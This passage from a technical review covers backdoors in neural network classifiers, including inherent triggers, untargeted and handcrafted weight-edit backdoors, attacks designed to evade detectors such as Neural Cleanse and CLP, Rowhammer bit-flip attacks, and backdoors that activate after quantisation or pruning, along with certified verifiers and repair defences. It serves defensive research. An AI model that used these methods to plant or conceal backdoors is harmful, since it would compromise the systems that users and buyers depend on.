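| Patch | 88.31% |
| Blend | 86.39% |
| Photo filter | 67.99% |
| Different pattern for each image (IAD) | 57.73% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 31.50% |

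Tao and colleagues don't find the composite result surprising, because replacing half of a picture is very likely to change its label, so the result is weak evidence of a hidden fault. The low figure for WaNet suggests that a network usually responds to this kind of warping only if an attacker has trained it to. Tao and colleagues also found a trigger that wasn't based on any planted attack, a small change to an image's frequencies that looks like ripples on water. It worked on 89.40% of images on average.

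The training data seem to be the main cause of these backdoors. Tao and colleagues trained three networks on different random samples, each containing 80% of the data. A patch computed for one network worked on 81% to 96% of images in the others. Someone could therefore compute a trigger on their own network and use it against one they have never seen. This doesn't always work. Triggers computed on ResNet-50, a common design, rarely worked on a vision transformer, which is a newer one.

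Pham and Sun's verifier covers inherent triggers of the shape and success rate that the user chose, and PECAN's check of each network covers them up to the chosen trigger size. RAB doesn't help, because a model trained on clean data may have the same weakness.

Tao and colleagues tested two other certified defences. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with black masks and certifies the prediction if it doesn't change. It certified 0.20% of images with an inherent patch, and none with three other types of trigger. The other defence is designed for universal perturbations of limited ℓ∞ size. It certified the correct label for 66% of MNIST images and 41% of CIFAR-10 images, but for none once an inherent patch was added. This doesn't disprove the method's guarantee, because a patch can be far larger than its ℓ∞ limit. A defence also shouldn't certify a prediction that the trigger has already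 made wrong.

### A trigger whose output varies

An attacker may be able to decide when a backdoor fires but not exactly which label the network then gives. The simplest way to build such an untargeted backdoor is to train a network to avoid the correct label on triggered images. Wu and Zhang tested an earlier attack of this kind on 1,000 images of one class, and 890 of them got the same wrong label, though nobody had chosen it as a target.

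Their own attack, CUBA, spreads the errors more evenly. A second network, trained together with the classifier, adds a faint change to each image. For these images, the training loss treats every wrong label as correct:

L = −Σ log softmax(z̃/τ)ₜ, summed over all wrong labels t

The vector z̃ contains the classifier's scores divided by their Euclidean length, and τ is a constant. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because z̃ always has length 1, training can't lower the loss by making one score ever larger. The attacker can also restrict the sum to a few chosen labels, such as two or five.

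When any wrong label was allowed, CUBA caused errors on 99.79% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on clean images was 93.49%, compared with 93.91% for a clean model. Wu and Zhang's score for how evenly the errors spread was 92.70%. With ten labels, this score can't fall below 70%, even if every image gets the same label, so 92.70% is further from perfect than it sounds. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored networks anomaly scores between 0.9 and 1.4, well below its alarm threshold of 2.

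A verifier that checks for targeted backdoors can correctly report a model as safe even though the model has an untargeted one. Suppose a 3×3 patch makes a digit classifier wrong on every image but spreads the errors evenly over the nine wrong labels. Pham and Sun's verifier, with θ = 0.9, checks whether any patch sends 90% of images to one label, and this patch sends only about 11% to each. If no other patch reaches 90%, SAFE is the correct verdict for all ten labels, although the patch makes the classifier useless. CUBA's trigger can change the whole image, so it is also outside the set of triggers the verifier checks.

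Zeng and colleagues' bound counts every misclassification, whichever label results, so it would cover an untargeted trigger that made the same small change to every image. CBD doesn't cover backdoors with several targets. RAB and PECAN can handle any number of target labels, but neither applies to CUBA, because CUBA's attacker controls the whole training process.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

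The person who plants a backdoor may not be the only one who can use it. A trigger can often be altered slightly and still work. *BELT* (2023) calls such variants "fuzzy" triggers and defines an upper bound on how much a trigger can be altered before it stops activating the backdoor.

Triggers that look quite different can also work. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made some without access to the original trigger or training data. They put a noise-removing network in front of the backdoored classifier, applied randomised smoothing, and searched for image changes that fooled the smoothed classifier. The altered images contained distinctive patches of colour, which a person cropped or imitated to make new triggers. These triggers worked on other images about as well as the original, or better.

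Sun, Agarwal and Kolter's method did not break clean classifiers. Tao and colleagues also tried it on a clean ImageNet model, where the resulting triggers worked only about 2% of the time. This is evidence that the method exploited the planted backdoor. But Tao and colleagues found many patches that do work on clean models when they used a different search.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether alternative triggers still work after somebody has repaired the model. They first compare the network's internal values for clean and triggered images. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d. For each image, they then search for a small change that maximises

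J(x) = −CE(f(x), y) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

CE is the ordinary training loss for the target label y, so the first term rewards changes that produce this label. The second rewards changes that move the internal values φ(x) along d, with weight β. Each pixel may change by at most ε, which was 32/255 in the main experiment.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 after either BAN's repair step or NAD, a repair method that retrains the network to imitate a clean one.

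| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| IAD | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues claim in their introduction that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, but none of these eight results is that high. They also retrained networks on correctly labelled images that carried alternative triggers. On one architecture, a new search with ε = 8/255 still succeeded on 95% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four attacks, and on 10% for the fourth, IAD.

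The experiments show that a repaired model can be unsafe even when the original trigger rarely works. It is less clear whether the new triggers use the planted backdoor. Each one is computed for a single image, so it is also an adversarial example, and this kind of search can often make a clean network output a chosen label too. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers worked about as often as chance on clean networks, but they don't report searching for new triggers on those networks.

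An ordinary adversarial attack, which doesn't use d, also did at least as well as theirs in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18 with ε = 32/255. Their definition of the "backdoor region" covers every set of internal values that leads to the target label, so it also includes normal pictures of the target class. A single alternative trigger that worked on many images would be better evidence, but they leave this for future work.

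If Pham and Sun's verifier proves that no 3×3 patch reaches a given success rate, the proof also covers any alternative triggers of that shape. A repaired network needs a new proof. To cover changes that differ from image to image, a certificate must allow for that variation and have a large radius. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 32/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of almost 7.

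Certificates over training data can be more useful here than for inherent triggers. If the poisoning stays within RAB's limits, an alternative trigger can't make the certified prediction differ from what the same system would predict if trained on clean data.

### Backdoor or robustness fault

Calling a weakness a backdoor can seem wrong if nobody planted it or can trigger it at will. Ordinary networks have many weaknesses, and calling each of them a backdoor makes the word less useful. On this view, Tao and colleagues found 315 robustness faults.

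Tao and colleagues compare inherent backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which can be deliberate or accidental. Their definition doesn't consider intent, and an attacker can use either kind to the same effect. The comparison is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use.

The objection doesn't apply to the dropout attack, because somebody planted the behaviour and chose its output, even if chance decides when it fires. Nobody planted the inherent triggers, as it says, but anyone who finds one can use it at will. "Robustness fault" is probably the better name for them, as it also suggests a more suitable repair. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, hardly affected inherent triggers, and NAD did little better. Tao and colleagues explain that these triggers rely on features the network learned from normal data. Retraining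 a network on the patches they had found worked better. It reduced the success rate of new patches from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%, but composite triggers still worked every time.

The distinction matters most to a buyer checking whether a supplier is honest. Neural Cleanse found 24 triggers with high success rates in Tao and colleagues' clean models, and two other scanners found 53 and 65. A buyer who took these triggers as proof of tampering would have accused honest suppliers.

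## Backdoors written directly into the weights

Anyone who has the file of a trained network, such as a dishonest supplier, can carry out a parameter attack by changing some of the weights directly, without poisoning any data. Data poisoning changes the weights only through training, so the poisoner chooses the examples but has little control over how they affect each weight. Someone who edits the file can choose the new value of each weight they change and leave the rest alone.

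In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argue that researchers had confused the goal of planting a backdoor with poisoning, which is only one way to do it. They describe three attackers who could edit a model's weights instead: a training company that trains the model honestly and edits the weights afterwards, a stranger who downloads a public model and uploads an altered copy, and an employee with access to a company's models.

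### A path from the trigger to the label

A single neuron can check a simple condition. Let x₁ and x₂ be two pixels, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white). A ReLU neuron with weights −1 and 1 computes

max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The result is 1 if the first pixel is black and the second is white, and 0 in the other three cases. If a large weight connects this neuron to the score for one label, every image with this pattern gets that label. Ordinary images often contain this pattern, so a usable trigger needs more pixels. The attacker also has to fit the check into a network that already uses its neurons for other things.

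Many neurons in a trained network contribute little to its accuracy, and Hong and colleagues used some of these to add a backdoor without retraining. They looked for neurons that they could switch off without losing accuracy and that already reacted somewhat differently to the trigger. They then changed weights by hand to widen this difference and to link the neurons to the target label. For some networks, they also adjusted the trigger's pattern to suit the network.

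On four image datasets, these handcrafted backdoors worked on at least 96% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Inserting a backdoor took a few minutes on a laptop for the simpler networks and about an hour for a large face-recognition network. The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample images to see how the neurons respond. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, while data poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well.

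*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents DFBA, an attack that removes the need for sample images. DFBA uses one neuron in every layer except the output layer, or one filter per layer in a convolutional network. The first-layer neuron works as a switch. It depends only on the pixels under a patch, and the attacker computes a patch pattern that turns it on. The neurons in the middle layers amplify the signal, and the output layer uses it to raise the target label's score and lower the others. Clean images rarely turn the switch on, so the backdoor usually has no effect on them.

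Cao and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on every dataset and network they tried, with an accuracy loss below 3%. They also state theorems that, under assumptions they call mild, Neural Cleanse can't detect the backdoor and fine-tuning can't remove it.

Neural Cleanse and fine-tuning both take small steps in the direction that lowers a loss. When a ReLU neuron is well below its activation threshold, small changes to the image or to the neuron's weights leave its output at 0. These changes don't affect the loss through that neuron, so the neuron gives neither method a direction to step in.

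### What defenders lose

Data filters and certificates over training data don't cover edited weights. Defences that make training more resistant to poisoning don't help either, because the attacker edits the weights after training.

Hong and colleagues suggest requiring outside trainers to prove cryptographically that they trained the network exactly as agreed. A customer with such a proof could rely on training certificates again. But training on modern hardware isn't exactly repeatable, because of the way the chips speed up arithmetic, and efficient proofs for computations of this size didn't exist when they wrote. The proof also wouldn't help if the agreed training data were already poisoned.

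Handcrafted backdoors also lack some side effects of poisoning that defenders could use. As described earlier, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter could make new triggers for a poisoned network without knowing the original one. Hong and colleagues applied this method to their own networks. On fully connected networks, the new triggers worked on 44% to 97% of images when the backdoor came from poisoning, but only on 13% to 19% when it was handcrafted, not far above the roughly 10% expected by chance. On convolutional networks, the gap was smaller for SVHN (house numbers), with rates of 44% to 47% for poisoning and 20% to 23% for handcrafting. On CIFAR-10, the method failed on both kinds of network.

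Poisoning also tends to bias a network's mistakes. When Hong and colleagues made adversarial examples for poisoned networks, the networks often misclassified them as the target label. The handcrafted networks had no such bias and classified adversarial examples more accurately, in one case with 62% accuracy compared with 15%. A buyer who tests robustness before accepting a network might therefore be reassured by a handcrafted network's results.

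### Noise, clipping, retraining and trigger inversion

A defender who suspects that the weights have been edited can try to disrupt the edits. Random noise should remove small edits, and clipping (capping the size of every weight) should remove large ones. Hong and colleagues increased each disturbance until the network had lost 5% of its accuracy, assuming that a defender wouldn't accept a larger loss. They also tried fine-pruning, and fine-tuning for five passes over clean data. The table shows the range of attack success rates afterwards.

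| Defence | Handcrafted backdoor | Poisoned backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the weights | 98–100% | No figure |
| Clipping the weights | 86–100% | No figure |
| Fine-tuning | 88–100% | 82–100% |
| Fine-pruning, SVHN | 89–96% | 69–80% |
| Fine-pruning, CIFAR-10 | 81–90% | 93–98% |

The paper's main text gives 98% as the lower limit for both noise and clipping, but the detailed results for clipping go as low as 86%.

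These results show that the defences are weak, but not that handcrafting makes a backdoor much harder to remove. Fine-tuning left most poisoned backdoors in place too. Fine-pruning was less effective against handcrafted backdoors on SVHN and more effective on CIFAR-10, even though the attackers had chosen their filters to survive pruning. Five passes is also a limited test. Hong and colleagues accept that fine-tuning will always succeed if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training a new network.

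Changing the trigger allowed these backdoors to evade Neural Cleanse. On MNIST, with checkerboards larger than 12×12 pixels, Neural Cleanse flagged the network at most 10% of the time, and the trigger still worked on over 98% of images. With an 8×8 checkerboard, lowering the trigger's success rate to 93% reduced detection to 0%. Neural Cleanse searches for small masks that activate a backdoor reliably, so larger or less reliable triggers are harder for it to detect. An attacker who poisons the training data could enlarge a trigger just as easily, so these results are better evidence of a weakness in Neural Cleanse than of any special power of weight edits.

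### An ordinary patch, planted differently

Most of the handcrafted backdoors used a plain 4×4 patch, and DFBA also uses a patch, the same kind of trigger that BadNets planted through poisoned data. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses no trigger. It fine-tunes a network without the original training data so that the network assigns a chosen label to certain unaltered inputs. How a backdoor is installed and what kind of trigger it uses are independent, so a defender who knows one can infer almost nothing about the other.

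A certificate may cover only certain ways of planting a backdoor, or only certain triggers. Suppose one attacker poisons a few training images with a faint blend, and another edits a network's weights so that it responds to a 4×4 patch. RAB may cover the blend if the poisoned images stay within its radius, but it can't cover the edited network. Pham and Sun's verifier, set to 4×4 patches, covers the edited network but not the blend.

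Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can find every backdoor in a network from an untrusted supplier, just as no program can find every piece of malicious code in other software. They point out that an attacker making an adversarial example may change, say, 1,024 pixels by at most 3%, while an attacker with access to the network's millions of weights can change any of them by any amount.

This is a good argument against trying to guess which weights somebody edited, but Pham and Sun's verifier searches only over triggers, so it doesn't have to guess. Even if the general claim is true, a proof about one trigger family is still possible.

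The handcrafted MNIST network might be small enough to check, since it had a single hidden layer of 32 neurons and Pham and Sun ran their full test on networks with several layers of up to 50. A 4×4 patch has 16 free pixels and 25 × 25 = 625 possible positions. Since the planted patch worked on every test image, the theorem limits the chance of a SAFE verdict for the target label to the stated error, such as 1%. Hong and colleagues didn't try such a verifier, so we don't know whether it would return UNSAFE or UNKNOWN. The 12×12 checkerboard would be much harder to check, because its 144 free pixels make the bounds looser.

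CBD, the certified detector, may not cover even the small patch. A white 4×4 patch on a black background has an ℓ2 size of 4, which is above the limit of 1.64 in the earlier example.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Any backdoor that makes a network respond to a trigger must be in its parameters, unless the attacker has changed the network's design or the program that runs it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks that are hard to see in the images are also hard to find in the weights. It ran 12 earlier attacks against 17 defences. Only one of the 12, DFBA, directly edits the weights of a trained network.

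To see where a backdoor sits, they measured how strongly each channel (the output of one filter) reacts to the trigger. For channel k, they averaged over a set D of clean images:

TACₖ = (1/|D|) Σ ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(x′)‖₂

Here fₖ(x) is the channel's output for a clean image x, and x′ is the same image with the trigger. In the backdoored networks, a few channels had far higher values than the rest.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute this. One substitute, which can be computed from the weights alone, is an upper bound on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input. A defence called CLP removes channels for which this bound is unusually high, so it needs no images. FT-SAM, another of the defences, fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights.

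On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 attacks failed (a success rate below 60%) against at least one of the nine defences that repair a network. CLP reduced the success rate of nine attacks to below 10%, and FT-SAM reduced all 12 to below 24%. FT-SAM did less well on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where three of the eight attacks tested still succeeded at least 76% of the time.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for some of the attacks. I-BAU fine-tunes a network on image changes that mislead it.

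| Attack | No defence | CLP | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 49.02% | 43.96% | 2.84% | 76.02% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.54% | 99.61% | 1.73% | 8.84% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 2.12% | 0.99% | 1.03% | 0.81% |
| DFBA | 100% | 9.57% | 10.10% | 5.24% | 100% |
| Grond | 98.04% | 87.89% | 94.28% | 80.07% | 93.92% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the blended trigger, as in the tests on BAN, but CLP removed it without any data. A trigger that covers the whole image can therefore depend on only a few channels.

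DFBA was less robust than its theorems might suggest. All four pruning methods reduced its success rate to below 10%, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to about 10%. Two other forms of fine-tuning, including I-BAU, left it at 100%. Either the assumptions of the fine-tuning theorem didn't hold for this network or the test differed from the procedure it covers, so these results don't refute it. A backdoor that runs through a single neuron per layer is also vulnerable to pruning, because removing any one of those neurons breaks the path.

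The last row is Grond, Xu and colleagues' own attack, which they designed to leave less of a trace. The attacker controls the training and overwrites weights during it, rather than directly editing a finished network. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. After each pass over the data, the attacker weakens the channels that a defence like CLP would remove. Training then rebuilds the backdoor from what remains, and over many passes the backdoor spreads across the network.

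Grond's success rate stayed at 80% or higher against all nine repair methods on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also report that it evaded all five model detectors they tested. But in this version of the attack, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, or half of the images in the target class. When the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the training set, the lowest success rate after a repair was still 76.92%.

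Part of this resistance could come from the trigger rather than the training method. Grond's trigger is a universal perturbation, computed on a clean network to push images towards the target label, so it might cause even some networks without a backdoor to misclassify images. Repairing the weights wouldn't remove that effect.

### Comparing traces in three places

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the images, the network's internal values and its parameters. They trained or edited networks on four datasets. The main analysis uses 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks that differ in attack, dataset and poisoning rate.

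They used two established measures for the parameters and added one of their own. "Amplification" in the table is the highest value across channels of the bound that CLP relies on. "Reaction" is the highest TAC value in the last convolutional layer. The combined measure divides each channel's reaction by that of the same channel in a clean network, so that a trigger's size alone doesn't raise the value. It then multiplies the result by the channel's amplification and averages over the layer. All figures are for CIFAR-10, and every attack except DFBA poisoned 5% of the training images.

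| Attack | Success rate | ℓ2 size of trigger | Amplification | Reaction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | – | 6.09 | – | – |
| BadNets patch | 100% | 2.84 | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 4.92 | 6.49 | 3.05 | 3.68 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 1.42 | 6.33 | 10.7 | 9.30 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 0.525 | 9.42 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 1.62 | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| DFBA | 100% | 2.99 | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

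DFBA stands out by a wide margin on two of the three measures. Its reaction value is about 29 times the highest value for any other attack on this dataset. On the combined measure, its value is ordinary and lower than that of a BadNets patch. Tajalli and colleagues explain that this measure covers only one layer and averages over all its channels, so a single extreme channel can have little effect on the result.

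DFBA's trace also depends on the network. On VGG16, another convolutional design, its reaction value was only about four times that of the next highest of the three attacks tested. The accuracy loss also varied, from 0.1 percentage points on one dataset to 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet, slightly more than Cao and colleagues found in their own tests.

Amplification is the most relevant column for a defender because it is the only one of the three parameter measures that doesn't require the trigger. The networks with a patch, blend or WaNet backdoor had values between 6.33 and 6.59, compared with 6.09 for the clean network. With only one clean network per dataset, it is impossible to tell whether a difference of 0.5 is unusual. CLP can still repair many such networks, probably because it compares the channels within a network instead of comparing one network's maximum with another's. However, a buyer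 who repairs a network this way doesn't learn whether it had a backdoor.

Grond's amplification was lower than the clean network's on three of the four datasets, so a test that looks only for high values would miss it there. A test that also looks for unusually low values might catch it, at least until an attacker adjusts for that too. The study also makes it less likely that Grond's pattern would work on every dataset even without a backdoor. On Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, the trigger worked on only 1.81% of images when the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training data.

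Tajalli and colleagues then ranked the 76 networks by each measure and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are in opposite order. Within each dataset, the average correlation between measures of the image and measures of the parameters was −0.28. It was −0.09 between images and internal values, and 0.42 between internal values and parameters.

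So a faint trigger doesn't imply a faint trace in the weights. The negative correlation gives some support to a trade-off, but the correlation is weak, and the 76 networks come from only ten attacks, each designed for a different purpose. BppAttack left the smallest trace in the images, an attack called Adap-Patch in the internal values, and Grond in the parameters. Adap-Patch often failed, reaching a success rate of at least 60% in only two of its eight networks, and a backdoor that doesn't work leaves little trace. But the same three attacks still left the smallest traces after Tajalli and colleagues excluded the failed networks.

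The parameter measures apply only to convolutional networks, so this study has no parameter results for its transformer. Neither this study nor the one that introduced Grond included the handcrafted backdoors made by Hong and colleagues, who kept their edited weights within the range of the original weights in each layer. When they plotted the weights of one type of network, they couldn't tell the edited version from a clean one. Such a plot is a much cruder test than CLP, so it is unclear whether handcrafted backdoors would survive the newer defences.

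### Weight analysis in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI gave several research teams years to develop detectors for finished networks, and tested the detectors on networks the teams hadn't seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the network on any input.

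Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small networks when the team had a reference set of similar networks. It was much less effective on large, complex networks, where the backdoor's effect on the statistics was too small to notice. Trigger inversion needed far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the networks got larger.

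This general judgement may not fit parameter attacks well. A detector trained on a reference set of poisoned networks learns the traces of poisoning, and Hong and colleagues showed that handcrafted backdoors can lack some of these traces. DFBA is hard to find by trigger inversion because its switch gives the search no direction to follow, but its single path is conspicuous in the weights. A buyer would do better to use both methods than to choose one. Even so, some weight edits are provably hard to detect under cryptographic assumptions.

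Methods also transferred poorly between fields. Detectors for image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible text triggers for the usual searches to be feasible. They also consider complete backdoor removal unsolved, since a defender can't be sure that a repair has removed everything.

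They recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where a model came from. If the model is a copy of a public one, and the original publisher is honest and still offers the file, the user can simply compare the two files, which will reveal even a single changed weight. This doesn't help a customer who ordered a new network from a dishonest trainer, because there is no honest original. The comparison also covers only the stored file, and an attacker may be able to change the weights in memory after the program has loaded them.

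## Weights and arithmetic that change after the check

A certificate for a finished network applies to one set of weights and one model of arithmetic, usually exact calculation with real numbers. The network that later runs may differ in either. A memory fault can change a weight, a user can compress the network to fit a smaller device, and two computers can round the same sum differently. Attackers can use each of these differences to get a backdoor past a check.

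### One flipped bit

Most networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. Flipping one of the last of these 23 bits hardly changes the weight. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴. A weight that large ruins the whole network, and users would notice the failure.

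*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called OneFlip. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips that lets one program change bits belonging to another. OneFlip picks a weight that flipping a single bit makes moderately larger, for example by turning 0.75 into 1.5. It then computes a trigger that greatly increases the signal passing through that weight. On normal images, the larger weight makes little difference. Earlier attacks chose the trigger first and then looked for bits to suit it, which could take tens or even hundreds of flips.

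Li and colleagues report near-perfect attack success and almost no loss of accuracy in tests on four image datasets, including ImageNet, and four network designs, including a vision transformer. The attacker needs to know the model's weights, have a few normal images, and run a program on the same machine as the model.

SoleFlip, another one-bit attack from 2025, seems hard to find by trigger inversion. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered for the target class looked much like those for ordinary classes on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. Neural Cleanse classifies patterns by the size of their masks, so visual similarity alone is fairly weak evidence.

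Researchers disagree about how practical such attacks are. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) claims to be the first to plant a backdoor through memory faults on real hardware, and criticises earlier proposals for assuming that attackers can flip bits with perfect precision. *ROBBIN* (2026) makes a similar criticism of later attacks, including OneFlip. Only some bits on a given memory chip will flip, and unplanned flips elsewhere can reduce both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. A backdoor that works on one machine may therefore fail on another, but *ROBBIN* aims to overcome this obstacle by designing attacks around the faults of a particular device.

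### Proving that a flipped bit changes no label

Zhang and colleagues' program, BFAVerifier, tries to prove in advance that bit flips can't change a network's answer. It works on networks with quantised weights, which the computer stores as small integers. An 8-bit weight is an integer from −128 to 127, multiplied by a fixed step size. Flipping its sign bit changes 85 to 85 − 128 = −43. A single flip can change the integer by at most 128, so the possible damage is far smaller than with floating-point weights.

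Let I be a set of similar inputs that should all get the label g. The attacker may choose any one parameter and flip up to n of its bits. If N^ρ is the network after attack ρ, BFAVerifier tries to prove that

argmax N^ρ(x) = g for every x in I and every permitted ρ

The simplest method would be to verify each altered network separately. A network with 52,460 8-bit parameters has 419,680 altered versions if the attacker can flip one bit, and about 8.5 million if the attacker can flip up to four bits of one parameter.

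BFAVerifier saves time by treating the parameter as an unknown within a range that contains every value the flips could produce. It extends DeepPoly, the bounding method in Pham and Sun's verifier, to carry this range through the network. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range and tries again. An exact solver then checks any unresolved parameters and either completes the proof or finds a working attack, unless it runs out of time. In a comparison on 8-bit networks, the range method took about 15 GPU hours, while checking the altered networks one by one took 488.

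The table shows some of the results, with a time limit of one hour per task. In the first row, the attacker could flip one bit and the image had to stay unchanged. The other rows combine limits of one, two and four flipped bits.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small MNIST networks, 8-bit | 8,280 to 52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
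| Two larger MNIST designs, 4-bit and 8-bit | 109,700 and 129,900 | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| Collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, 8-bit | About 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

BFAVerifier reached a definite answer in all 2,160 tasks on small MNIST networks. Zhang and colleagues describe this as verifying the absence of attacks in every task, but the first row shows that many of the answers were working attacks. They also suggest that larger networks resist bit flips better. The evidence for this is mixed, because the network with 52,460 parameters was vulnerable in all 20 of its tasks in the first row, while one with 28,480 was safe in all 20.

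The experiments included networks with up to 6 million parameters, but for these the researchers checked only a random sample of parameters. Across all network sizes, they proved about 98% to 99% of the sampled parameters safe for unchanged images. That isn't enough to certify a network, because an attacker may need only one vulnerable parameter.

BFAVerifier covers faults in one parameter at a time. Covering two at once would mean considering about 1.4 billion pairs in the network with 52,460 parameters. Zhang and colleagues leave full-precision networks, which OneFlip attacks, to future work. They argue that attackers can almost always compromise such networks, so testing them is more useful than trying to prove them safe.

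Their general definition can also express the absence of a backdoor, but the MNIST experiments only cover images that are unchanged or changed very slightly. A proof that bit flips can't change the label of a clean "7" doesn't cover a "7" with a patch on it. Ruling out one-bit backdoors would require a proof that covers every combination of permitted flip and permitted trigger.

### Checking the weights in memory

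A user can also run an integrity check to confirm that the weights in memory are still the certified ones. The check computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the loaded weights, and compares it with the hash of the certified file. With a good hash function, flipping any number of bits, even one, almost certainly changes the hash. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of weights, so the method is practical for networks of any size.

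The check covers the weights only at the moment it runs. If a bit flips just afterwards, the network may give wrong answers until the next check. Checking more often shortens this period but takes more computing time. BFAVerifier could reduce that time because it lists every vulnerable parameter, perhaps along with some safe ones. The user could then protect only the listed parameters, which Zhang and colleagues suggest might be as few as 0.01% of the total. The list holds only for the inputs and faults that the analysis covered, so checking all the weights is safer if the user has enough computing time.

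Some memory also corrects errors automatically. Zhang and colleagues call this an effective defence, but say that no existing defence is guaranteed to remove all the risk from bit flips.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Users often change the weights on purpose. Quantisation rounds them to save memory, and pruning sets some of them to zero. An attacker can prepare a backdoor that has no effect until the user quantises or prunes the model.

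Consider a neuron that receives three pixels, each either 0 or 1:

max(0, 0.06x₁ + 0.06x₂ + 0.06x₃ − 0.2)

When all three pixels are 1, the sum is −0.02, so the neuron's output is 0. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 changes the sum to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the neuron turns on. It stays off if only two pixels are 1. If this neuron controls a backdoor, the three-pixel trigger works only after rounding. Real attacks spread such effects over many weights during training.

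Pham and Sun's verifier could therefore correctly return SAFE for the original network even though the rounded one has a working backdoor.

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, presented a defence against these backdoors in 2026. Their method, LMR, needs a small set of clean images and repairs the network before compression. It works in four steps:

1. Train a copy of the network to misclassify the clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. The label that now gets the highest average log-probability is the suspected target.
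2. Retrain the original network so that, on clean images from other classes, the target's score is at least 3 below the highest other score.
3. In the last layer, remove the inputs whose weights for the target label changed most during step 2.
4. Retrain briefly to restore accuracy on the target class.

The wider gap between the scores is meant to absorb the shift that a trigger or compression causes. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after compressing the network, either by quantising its weights to 8 bits or by pruning half of it. MNP is an earlier general defence that removes neurons, and EFRAP targets backdoors that depend on quantisation.

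| Attack | No defence | EFRAP | MNP | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 99.73% | 0.60% | 0.70% | 0.47% |
| Quantisation, with a clean network as teacher | 99.58% | 0.61% | 1.01% | 0.14% |
| Pruning | 99.99% | 99.38% | 4.71% | 1.54% |

Before pruning, the third backdoor worked on only 0.40% of triggered images, so testing the original network would have revealed almost nothing, even with the correct trigger.

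Yang and colleagues state that no earlier defence handled both ordinary and compression-dependent backdoors, and they list MNP as ineffective against the second type. MNP does much better than this in their own results. LMR's advantage over MNP is clearer in accuracy on clean images, where the compressed networks averaged 89.03% after LMR and 85.06% after MNP.

The main test used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. LMR also reduced the success of the quantisation attacks to below 0.6% on two other network designs. However, the tests covered only three known attacks, and an attacker who knows about the score gap could try to train a backdoor that overcomes it. The gap holds for the clean images used in retraining, but there is no proven limit on what a trigger can do.

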